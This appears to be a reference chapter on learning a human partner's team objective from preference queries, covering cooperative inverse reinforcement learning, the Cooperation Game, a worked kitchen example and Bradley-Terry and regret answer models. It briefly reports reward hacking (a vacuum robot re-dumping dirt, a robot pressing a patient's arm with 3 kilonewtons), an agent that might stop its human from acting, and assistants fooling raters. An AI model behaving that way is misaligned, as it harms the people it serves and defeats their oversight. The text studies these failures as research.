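# Learning a human partner's team objective from preference queries

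## What the agent does not know and how it can ask

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error, using numerical rewards for the results of its actions. Usually a designer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns these rewards, before training starts. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent instead shows a person many pairs of recordings of behaviour, asks which recording in each pair is better, and estimates a reward function from the answers. In most of this research the person only watches. In a smaller body of work, the person and the agent work side by side on a task, and one reward function that only the person knows scores them both. That reward function, by which the person judges what the pair does together, is the team objective.

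### The peg and the plate

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with Baxter, a two-armed robot. The human controls one arm, which holds a peg, and the agent controls the other, which holds a square plate with a hole in it. The human has already decided to move the peg to a particular spot and insert it there. The human also wants the plate to be horizontal, to reach the spot in time and, for safety, to come in slowly. The pair has done well if the peg ends up in the hole without a collision and the plate arm has moved as the human wanted.

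At the start, the agent does not know the goal (a level plate at a certain place), how the human prefers to get there, or the human's plan for where the peg will be and what path it will take. Knowing one of these is not enough to infer the others. An agent that knew the goal and the plan could still move the plate fast enough to frighten its partner, and one that knew only the preferred manner might approach slowly and hold the plate level in the wrong place. Even an agent that knew the full team objective might not know the plan, because the human may be content with the plate anywhere in a large region and at any angle, as Bhambri and colleagues point out. Many meeting points would then earn the same reward, and the agent would still have to find out which one the human is heading for.

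The agent can ask a preference query, in which it shows the human two team behaviours, usually as video, and the human says which is better. A team behaviour is a stretch of the task showing the situations that arose and what both partners did in them. The human makes a single choice based on everything in the clips. They may prefer the left-hand video for the angle of the plate, for the speed of the approach, or because the peg went where they intend to take it. One answer cannot separate these reasons, so the agent needs many answers.

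### States, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a state describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the two arms, the peg and the plate. An action is what one partner does in a state. A policy is a partner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it gives either a single action or probabilities over several. After both partners act, the world enters a new state and the reward function assigns a number to what happened.

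The return of a behaviour is the total reward collected over it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 1, this is a plain sum. With a single agent, each reward depends on the state and the agent's action. In a team, it depends on the state and both partners' actions, so the agent cannot tell from the state alone how good its own action is.

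Preference queries depend on the fact that returns rank behaviours. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A driver who arrives safely nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is worse than a guaranteed safe drive but better than staying parked. Someone who knows the rewards can derive this ranking, but the agent has to infer the rewards from a person's rankings, so it needs an assumption about how the person's answers depend on returns.

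The assumption that both partners receive the same reward comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models the situation as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that does not. Their interests do not conflict, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a separate reward for either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps this premise, and the human and robot again act in a shared environment where the robot does not initially know the human's objective.

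Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also define a best response as the policy that earns the most reward, given a fixed policy for the other partner. If the human is going to bring the peg to shoulder height on the left, the agent's best response is to bring the plate there too, level, slowly and in time. To compute this response, the agent needs the human's policy and the team objective, but at first it doesn't know either.

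### Why the human does not simply write the reward down or show the agent what to do

The most direct remedy would be for the human to write out the team objective as a formula, but people are bad at this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues retell a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how one would write a reward for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table when the formula has to be in terms of the robot's sensor readings. In the peg task, "horizontal" is easy to express, but "slowly" conflicts with "in time", so the formula needs a number for how much lateness a gentle approach is worth, which the human may never have thought about.

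The person who understands the task often has no training in reinforcement learning, so an engineer has to write the reward for them, as Muslimani and colleagues describe. Engineers also choose different rewards for the same task. In a small study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), eleven participants tuned a reward for the same simulated moon landing, and their weights for distance, tilt, crashes and safe landings varied widely.

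Language models can now write reward functions from a description of the task, which removes much of the labour but not the difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares published methods in which a model proposes reward code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. One robot trained this way to scratch a patient's itch in simulation scored well on the reward that came with the task, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the paper's authors also rated recordings for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion and only 0.54 for naturalness. Two raters provide only weak evidence, but the result fits the peg example. People can agree that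 the peg is in the hole and still differ over how the plate should have arrived, so a reward function tuned to one person's taste may be wrong for another, which is a reason to ask the particular human the agent will work with.

In the same study, raters' judgements of completion followed the benchmark score only weakly on tasks where success depends on contact force (a correlation of 0.36, against 0.78 on a set of simpler manipulation tasks). Force is hard to see on video, which is a problem for preference queries that compare clips. A plate arm that jams against the peg might look just like one that meets it gently. If so, comparing more silent clips would not teach the agent to press less hard.

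Bhambri and colleagues also considered spoken or written instruction, but objected in 2023 that it may require an expert's understanding of the robot's inner workings and a way to specify rewards that the agent cannot exploit. Language models have weakened the objection about expertise, since they can now turn a layperson's description into reward code. The scratching robot suggests that the objection about exploitation still holds.

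The other obvious remedy is demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good or nearly so. In the peg task, the human holds the peg and never controls the arm with the plate, so the human does not produce the behaviour that the agent most needs to see. Someone could perhaps guide the plate arm by hand, but that demonstration would leave out the partner the arm has to work with. Christiano and colleagues raise a related problem with robots that have many joints and a shape quite unlike a human body, where a person can recognise good movement but cannot demonstrate it.

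Kaufmann and colleagues list further weaknesses of demonstrations. Observed behaviour generally does not uniquely determine the reward behind it, a learner struggles to do better than its demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that efficient behaviour can teach poorly. Someone who makes coffee quickly while a robot watches never shows it where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long, whereas a good teacher would slow down and explain.

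These objections concern demonstrations of the agent's part. What the human does with the peg still indicates where the human is going and, less directly, what the human wants. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies this kind of learning with two partners who act at the same time, only one of whom knows the reward function.

### From a human who watches to a human who acts

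When learning from comparisons began, the human did not take part in the task. Earlier researchers had let people reward the agent directly, advise it on its actions, or criticise those actions. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the use of preferences to Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who arrived at the idea independently in two 2011 papers.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues made learning from preference queries work at a much larger scale. Their system ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acted and adjusted its policy to earn more of the reward that a neural network predicted. In the second, the system showed a person pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and the person could choose one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. In the third, the system updated the network to fit the answers collected so far. The researchers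 asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers brought the agent close to the performance of one that could see the true reward. A person needed three to five seconds for an average query, and across the experiments people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The system could also learn tasks for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries, which the researchers answered in under an hour. Results on Atari video games were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level on human answers, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. When the system collected all its answers at the start of training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points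 but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The system therefore has to keep asking questions during training, because a better agent gets into situations that the early clips never showed. The approach later became a central part of training large language models.

In all of this, the human does not act in the task. Christiano and colleagues describe their setting as a shared-reward game in which the human can only state preferences. How good the backflip is does not depend on what the person watching does next. But when the human also holds the peg, the same movement of the plate can be excellent or useless depending on where the peg goes.

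The clips also change, because they must now show both partners. The agent can record the real human at work or fill in the human's part with imagined actions. Recording demands a lot of the human, who, as Bhambri and colleagues observe, must then follow the policy throughout training, possibly for millions of steps, as well as answer queries. Imagined actions require no extra work from the human, but they can make the human's answers misleading. If the peg in the video moves in a direction the human would never take, the human may reject the clip for a fault unrelated to the plate arm.

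The human's behaviour is also no longer fixed. A person who sees the agent hesitate may exaggerate a movement to make the plan clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* presents it as a general property of such games that the human's best policy depends partly on what the robot currently believes about the objective.

Bhambri and colleagues presented their work as a first exploration of preference-based learning beyond the single-agent setting. The field has grown since then, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) cites several 2025 papers on preference learning for more than one agent. Bhambri and colleagues' paper is still a useful starting point here because the human in it both judges the team and belongs to it.

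### A kitchen with two possible objectives

A much smaller task than the peg and the plate allows exact arithmetic. The task and its numbers are invented for this reference. A human and an agent share a kitchen for a single step. The human either cooks or serves, and at the same time the agent either fetches ingredients or clears tables. The team objective is either A or B, and only the human knows which.

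| Human + agent | Reward under A | Reward under B |
|---|---|---|
| cook + fetch | 3 | 3 |
| cook + clear | 1 | 1 |
| serve + fetch | 0 | −4 |
| serve + clear | 4 | 0 |

Objective B is the same as objective A, except that it reduces the reward by 4 for both outcomes in which the human serves. A could describe a person who is happy to wait on tables, and B one who would much rather not. Since the task lasts one step, the return equals the reward in the table, and a policy is a choice of action.

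The best joint plan is serve + clear under A, which earns 4, and cook + fetch under B, which earns 3. However, the agent's best response to each human action is the same under both objectives. If the human cooks, fetching earns 3 and clearing earns 1 under either objective. If the human serves, clearing beats fetching by 4 to 0 under A and by 0 to −4 under B. An agent that could see the human's choice before acting would therefore not need to know the objective. This agent has to choose at the same time as the human, so it needs the objective to predict what the human will do. If A holds but the agent assumes B, it expects the human to cook and fetches ingredients, but the human serves and the pair earns 0 instead of 4. If B holds but the agent assumes A, it clears tables while the human cooks, and the pair earns 1 instead of 3.

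A preference query can prevent this. The agent shows the human two clips, cook + fetch in one and serve + clear in the other. A human with objective A prefers serve + clear, by a return of 4 to 3, and a human with objective B prefers cook + fetch, by 3 to 0. If the human always picks the behaviour with the higher return, one answer identifies the objective. Each objective has only one best joint plan, so the answer also reveals the human's plan, provided that the human aims for the best joint plan and trusts the agent to do its half. In the peg task, where many meeting points may be equally good, the agent could know the objective exactly and still have to find out where the peg is going.

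## Defining the shared task and what the objective covers

The kitchen is a small instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the shared-reward game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state after both players act, a discount factor, and a set Θ of reward parameters. Each parameter θ specifies one candidate reward function, so in the kitchen θ is either A or B. The reward at each step, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), depends on the state, the human's action, the agent's action and θ.

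At the start, the first state and θ are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, though both players know how likely each value was. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions.

The agent and the human receive identical payoffs, but the agent does not take on the human's desires. A robot that watches its owner in the morning may infer that the owner wants coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot should not want coffee itself. Its goal throughout is to earn reward for the human, and it uses what it learns about θ to do so.

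The benchmark for such a game is the optimal policy pair, which earns the most on average if the players can agree on a plan before the human learns θ. Suppose A and B are equally likely in the kitchen. The agent has heard nothing and chooses at the same time as the human, so it must take the same action under both objectives. If they agree that the agent will fetch, the human does best to cook under either objective, and the pair earns 3. If they agree that it will clear, the human serves under A for 4 and cooks under B for 1, an average of 2.5. The optimal pair therefore earns 3. If the agent knew θ, the pair would earn 4 under A and 3 under B, an average of 3.5, so the answer to one preference query raises the average by half a point.

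Real partners may not have agreed on a joint plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a human to follow half of one, and they leave coordination to later work. The definition also assumes that the human knows θ from the start. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study people who are still learning what they want, and point out that methods that treat human choices as optimal or noisily optimal can fail with them. For example, someone who has never worked beside a robot arm may not yet know how fast is too fast.

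### The Cooperation Game

The 2016 work concentrates on apprenticeship, in which the human and the agent take turns and the agent later works alone. In the Human-AI PbRL Cooperation Game (PbRL is short for preference-based reinforcement learning), both partners act at once, as they do in the kitchen and in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*. The game comes from the researchers who introduced the peg and the plate. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, present it as a special case of CIRL with these elements:

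| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states | the one situation in which both choose |
| Aᴴ | the human's actions | cook, serve |
| Aᴿ | the agent's actions | fetch, clear |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | the task ends after one step |
| R_θ | the reward for a state and both actions, as the human sets it | the column for A or the column for B |
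| γ | the discount factor | no effect in a single step |
| H_Π | human flexibility | 1 if the human will only serve |
| H_B | access to the human's policy | the share of training episodes in which the human really cooks or serves |

The first six come from CIRL and the last two are new. The Cooperation Game leaves out CIRL's set of candidate objectives, Θ, and the agent's initial probabilities over it. Its agent instead fits a reward function to the human's answers.

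Before play begins, the human works out which pairs of policies would be acceptable, then follows their own policy from one of those pairs. The agent acts at random at first and stores what happens. It draws pairs of behaviours from this store for its preference queries, and the human prefers the one with the higher return. In CIRL, the agent asks no such explicit questions and learns by watching the human.

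Human flexibility describes how set the human is on one way of working. Bhambri and colleagues call a human ε-H-flexible when the number of different human policies among the solutions equals ε − 1, but this formula does not fit their simplest case, a human with a single policy. The count is then 1, so ε should be 2, yet they give this human an ε of 0 in one passage and 1 in a later definition. Their list of elements avoids this inconsistency by defining human flexibility as the number of different policies the human is willing to follow, so a human who insists on one policy has a flexibility of 1.

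Even the plain count is a rough measure. Two paths for the peg that differ by a centimetre count as two policies, just like two paths to opposite ends of the table. The count also doesn't show how the human picks among the policies. A human with objective A who is willing either to cook or to serve has a flexibility of 2. If they watch the agent and adapt, the pair can still do well. If they pick at random, the pair averages 2.5 with an agent that always clears and 1.5 with one that always fetches, compared with the 4 available when the human is sure to serve. Bhambri and colleagues motivate flexibility with a person who adapts, but in their experiments a simulated human draws a policy at random at the start of each episode (one run through the task).

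Access to the human's policy is Q/N, where N is the number of training episodes and Q is the number in which the agent can obtain the human's real actions. If the human is present for 100 of 1,000 episodes, access is 0.1. In the other episodes, Bhambri and colleagues have the agent substitute random actions for the human's. The ratio measures how much of the human's time is needed better than it measures what the agent knows, since an agent that built a good model of its partner in the first 100 episodes would need the human much less in the other 900.

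When flexibility and access are both 1, Bhambri and colleagues call the case Specified Orchestration. The human then acts as a fixed part of the environment, so the agent has a single-agent problem in which it only has to learn the reward. If the human in the kitchen always serves, the agent only has to learn that clearing is better than fetching, which is true under both A and B. They treat this case as a loose upper bound on how well preference-based learning can do in a team. The section on training covers how far performance falls below it.

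### What happened, or who did it

Both games allow the reward to depend on the two partners' actions, but a designer can choose not to use this option. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a block-building video game. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The reward is 1 for each action that brings the building one block closer to the plan and −1 for each that takes it one block further away, whoever performs it.

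A reward that depends only on the state is easier to learn. If each partner has ten actions, a table for this reward needs one number per state, compared with a hundred if the reward also depends on both partners' actions. This matters because the human can answer only a limited number of queries. In the peg task, the state includes the speeds of the arms, so a reward on states alone can still penalise a hasty approach.

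A reward that depends only on the state of the task cannot record who did the work. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, describe a person who unloads a dishwasher with a robot and does not trust it with the glasses. An empty dishwasher looks the same whoever took the glasses out, so a reward based only on its contents gives both outcomes the same value. The designer could add to the state a record of who carried what, but that would increase the number of states. If the team objective includes a division of labour, the reward has to depend on both partners' actions, either directly or through such a record.

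When their first training method struggled, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the agent only for its own actions, because a shared reward also depends on what the human does and so gives the agent a noisy signal. The agent's contribution to the house rose only from 2.2% to 3.5%. They also warn that such a reward no longer matches the shared game and could be dangerous, since the agent may gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

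### One reward function or three

The kitchen's two objectives differ only in how much the human dislikes serving. The reward equals a task part, which is 3, 1, 0 and 4 for the four outcomes, minus a personal penalty c whenever the human serves. Objective A has c = 0 and objective B has c = 4. An agent that knows the task part has to learn one number instead of four. To choose the best plan, it only needs to know whether c is above 1, because serve + clear gives a reward of 4 − c and cook + fetch gives 3.

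Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that a team's reward could be split into the limits of the environment, the task and the human's preferences. They keep a single function because preference-based methods have only ever learned one, and combining several is not straightforward. With a single function, the designer also doesn't have to decide in advance what counts as part of the task and what counts as a preference.

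Zhao and colleagues instead use a reward that is the sum of three parts. The task part covers what both partners achieve, the robot's part covers which actions suit the robot, and the human's part covers which jobs the human would like to do. Both partners know the first two parts, but only the human knows the third, so the robot infers it by watching the human work, without asking questions.

Their robot keeps a probability for each candidate version of the human's part. For each action the human could take, it computes a best-case reward, which the team would earn if the robot responded with the ideal matching action. It assumes that the human chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × best-case reward), where a larger β means a more consistent human. In the kitchen, the best case for serving is 4 under A and 0 under B, and the best case for cooking is 3 under both. With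 β = 1, the human serves with probability 0.73 under A and 0.05 under B. If the robot starts at even odds and sees the human serve, it raises its probability for A to about 0.94.

The robot then picks the action with the highest expected reward under these probabilities. Zhao and colleagues call this version the Bayesian Learner. Their second version, the Bayesian Information Seeking Learner, adds a bonus for actions that lead to situations where the human's next choice could reveal a lot. It drops the bonus once the leading candidates all predict the same human action.

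In the test task, the partners cleared objects from a shared workspace and had to lift heavy ones together. The researchers compared their two Bayesian robots with one that learned a single combined reward by standard inverse reinforcement learning and with one based on *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which expects the human to choose actions that teach. With simulated partners, each robot did best when the partner behaved as that robot expected. A fairer test used a consistent simulated human who averaged over everything the robot might do, which none of the robots assumed. Both Bayesian robots performed optimally with this partner and outperformed the robot that expected teaching. The bonus for information made no significant difference overall.

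Five people then tried all four robots in a pilot study, for three rounds each. These were the average shares of the best possible reward in the third round:

| Robot | Share of optimal reward |
|---|---|
| Bayesian Information Seeking Learner | 86% |
| Bayesian Learner | 72% |
| Single combined reward | 62% |
| Expects the human to teach | 48% |

The participants also rated the collaboration as more fluent with the two Bayesian robots. The group was small, and Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The gap of 10 to 24 points between the separated and the combined reward does not measure the benefit of separation alone, because the robot with the combined reward needed to see successful demonstrations before it could learn and so fell behind in the first round. In the simulations, the Bayesian robots also started with the set of values the human attached to the jobs and only had to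 work out which value belonged to which job. This gave them a large advantage, since a person at home would not supply those values.

The split limits which preferences the objective can express. The human's part depends only on the human's own action, so it can represent a person who prefers to carry the glasses but not one who minds how the robot carries the plates. Nor can it represent the wish for a gentle approach in the peg task, which concerns the agent's arm. Zhao and colleagues say that covering such wishes would mean adding the other partner's actions to the human's part, which would bring back many of the numbers that the split had removed. It is also unclear whether answers to queries could separate the parts at all.

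### Learning first or asking while acting

A designer also has to decide when the agent stops learning. In reward learning, the agent first estimates the objective and then acts as if the estimate were correct. In an assistance game (a newer name for the kind of game CIRL describes), the agent stays uncertain about the objective while it acts and can keep learning from the human.

Reward learning is appealing because its second stage is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, for which good methods exist. The agent also loses nothing by ignoring its uncertainty if it will learn nothing more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent acting alone after a learning phase does best to maximise the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it still considers possible.

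They illustrate this with office supplies. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, an agent that sees two staples should act as though θ were 1/6, the midpoint between 0 and 1/3. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch is worth 50, so the agent makes staples.

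The weakness is in the first phase. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each is worth 1, so a human who considers only their own turn makes two staples. The agent then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, giving up 0.02, the agent would have made the mixed batch, worth 50. A human who understands the agent will therefore not behave as a simple reward learner assumes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) raises the practical objection that people may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns. The 48% for the robot that expected teaching fits this, but a sample of five people is weak evidence.

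In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) object to collecting rewards or demonstrations before training, when the human is least sure what information would help the agent. An agent that learns as it works can leave a question until it matters, and can skip it if the answer would not be worth the trouble. With A and B equally likely in the kitchen, an answer is worth 0.5. If the agent is already 90% sure of A, the pair will average 3.7 if it clears the tables without asking and 3.9 if it asks, so the answer is worth only 0.2. If the time and attention the human spends answering are worth 0.3, the agent should ask in the first case but not in the second. The Cooperation Game as it stands cannot represent this comparison, because its actions do not include queries and its reward has no penalty for them, so someone has to set the number of questions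 from outside the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that an assistant trained to get high ratings from people gains by fooling them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true objective, so deceiving people doesn't increase it. The assistant can also start on work that is useful whatever the objective turns out to be. In Minecraft, it can dig the foundations knowing very little about the house, and it needs the details only for the decorations.

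When two players each hold private information, finding their best joint plan can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. In CIRL only θ is private, which allowed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). The POMDP has one hidden state for every combination of a world state and a θ, so the kitchen has two. But the decision-maker has to choose the agent's action together with a human action for every possible θ, which makes 2 × 2² = 8 choices in the kitchen and 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 with ten objectives. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth in the number of objectives by using the fact that the human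 already has full information. Its method also no longer requires a perfectly rational human.

A designer can simplify further by fixing a model of the human in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues recount that Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the agent's best response is then a single-agent POMDP. The Minecraft task is still hard because it has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most early guesses at where a block belongs are wrong and lose reward. Even the best-tuned version built only 7.2% of the house. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the plan of the house and the human's next action, and uses these predictions to look ahead before it acts. With a simulated human, it built 27%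 of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants also needed fewer actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

These results show that assistance games can work at a useful scale, but not that assistance beats learning from preference queries. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the two, partly because standard preference methods assume a single agent and partly because people would struggle to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. Their assistant also trained with two things that the agent in the peg task lacks: a large collection of sample houses, with the true reward available during training, and a model of human players that the researchers built from 18 recorded sessions. Nobody has a comparable collection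 of team objectives for a task with two arms, a peg and a plate.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. They measure success by how far the pair's total reward falls short of what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

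Bhambri and colleagues combine the two approaches. They define the task as a shared game in which the human acts, but their agent solves it by learning a reward function. The agent keeps asking questions during training, but at any moment it works from a reward function fitted to the answers so far rather than weighing a range of possible objectives. How well it serves the human therefore depends heavily on how it fits the reward function to those answers.

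## Turning the human's answers into an estimate of the objective

To infer a reward function from the human's picks, the agent needs an answer model, a formula for how likely each answer is if a given objective is the true one. The kitchen example has so far assumed that the human always picks the behaviour with the higher return. This is too strict, because real people misread clips and get tired, and a single mistake would permanently rule out the true objective.

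### The Bradley-Terry model

Bhambri and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is the usual choice in work on preference queries. It gives each option a positive strength, and the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total strength. A return can be negative, so it cannot serve as a strength itself, but its exponential is always positive and preserves the ranking. If R₁ and R₂ are the returns of two team behaviours, then

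P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the returns. If the returns are equal, the probability is 0.5. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by 1, it is 0.73.

In the kitchen query, the return of serve + clear is 1 higher than that of cook + fetch under A and 3 lower under B, so the human picks serve + clear with probability 0.73 under A and 0.05 under B. These probabilities match those for Zhao and colleagues' robot, which watched the human choose between the same returns.

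Suppose the agent starts at even odds and the human picks serve + clear. A Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each objective by the probability of this answer under that objective, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For A this is 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.366, and for B it is 0.5 × 0.047 = 0.024, so the probability of A rises to 0.366 / 0.390 = 0.94. If the human picks cook + fetch, the probability of B rises only to 0.78. That answer is weaker evidence because a human with objective A, for whom the two plans are only 1 apart, still picks cook + fetch 27% of the time.

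If the agent asks the same question twice and gets opposite answers, the pair is still evidence for A, because people contradict themselves more often when the options are close, and these options are closer under A. The probability of A is then 0.81. This calculation treats the two answers as independent, which may be wrong if the human misread the same clip both times.

The model can also multiply both returns by β, the measure of consistency that Zhao and colleagues use. At β = 0, the human answers at random. The figures above use β = 1.

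| β | Human with A picks serve + clear | Human with B picks serve + clear | Probability of A after "serve + clear" | Probability of B after "cook + fetch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.89 |

An agent that overestimates β will therefore be too confident in its estimate of the objective. If the agent learns the rewards from scratch, though, researchers can leave β at 1 and let the learned rewards grow or shrink to fit the answers. This works because doubling every reward has the same effect on the answers as doubling β, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

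### Fitting a reward function to many answers

The kitchen has two candidate objectives, so the agent can keep a probability for each. When a neural network represents the reward function, there are far too many candidates to list. Bhambri and colleagues instead look for the single network that makes the observed answers most likely, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ log P(the answer the human gave)

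The sum runs over all the queries, and P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula with the network's predicted returns. After the human answers "serve + clear" once, the loss is 0.31 for A and 3.05 for B, so A fits better. A model that gave each clip a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. When the human calls two clips equal, Knox and colleagues count the answer as half a preference for each.

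Each small training step lowers the loss by raising the predicted return of the clip the human picked and lowering that of the other clip. These changes are proportional to 1 − P, the probability the current network assigned to the opposite answer, so an answer the network already rated as very likely barely changes it.

The fitted function does not show how well the alternatives fit the human's answers. After a single answer of cook + fetch, an agent choosing between A and B by lowest loss would keep only B, although the Bayesian update still gives A a probability of 0.22.

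### One answer about two partners

The Bradley-Terry model adds up the rewards over a whole clip, so an answer raises or lowers the estimated reward of every moment in the clip together. It takes many different comparisons to find out which moment mattered. When an agent acts alone, the human can only object to something the agent did or caused. In a team, the clip also shows the human's own actions, and the human may be objecting to those.

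According to Bhambri and colleagues, the human prefers behaviour in which the human's actions match what they would really do, the agent's actions match what the human expects, and the return is higher as a result. These conditions can conflict, and the formula contains only the return. In their experiments, a script answered the queries based on the team's reward, so they did not test this description on people.

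Suppose the human has objective A but has settled on cooking, perhaps because the partners agreed earlier that the agent would fetch. When asked to choose between cook + fetch and serve + clear, the human picks cook + fetch because they already plan to cook. The agent treats this as evidence about the reward and raises its probability for objective B to 0.78. After three such answers, the probability is 0.98. The mistake doesn't reduce the reward while the human keeps cooking. But if the human later decides to serve, the agent will still be fetching, and the pair will get a reward of 0 instead of 4.

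More answers may not correct this. Suppose a human with objective A marks down by 4 any clip that shows them serving, only because they do not plan to serve. Each answer then has the same probability as it would under B, which includes the same penalty, so the agent cannot tell whether the human dislikes serving or just does not plan to serve this time.

The agent can also learn the wrong lesson about its own actions. Suppose a human with objective A plans to serve, and the agent fills in the human's part of its clips with imagined actions. It shows cook + clear, with a return of 1, and serve + fetch, with a return of 0. The human picks serve + fetch because they never intended to cook. The agent should clear tables when the human serves, but the human rejected the clip in which it clears. A reward function with a separate number for each of the four combinations would misjudge only these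 two. A neural network usually generalises, and if it does so across the human's actions, it may rate fetching above clearing.

Showing the same human action in both clips would remove this confusion, but the agent would not learn which objective is true. If the human serves in both, serve + clear beats serve + fetch by 4 points under both A and B, and the human picks it with probability 0.98. The agent therefore learns only how to respond to serving. To learn which objective is true, it has to compare clips in which the human takes different actions, and then the human's plan can affect the answer.

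An answer model could include the plan as well as the return. The agent would then have to estimate both from the same answers, or find out the plan some other way.

### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues object to the Bradley-Terry model as researchers usually apply it, even for an agent acting alone. They keep its formula but doubt that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first car because the scrape is penalised and the crash falls outside the clip, but most people would presumably favour the second.

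They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a behaviour departs from the best available decisions. For one step,

regret = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the most the agent can expect to earn from state s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it first takes action a. The regret of that action is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is 0 for the best action and positive for any other. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps, and the probability that the human prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁))).

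For example, suppose that each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The steps towards the goal have no regret. The steps away leave the agent seven steps from the goal, so the trip will take nine steps instead of five, a regret of 4. The regret model predicts a 0.98 probability that people will prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

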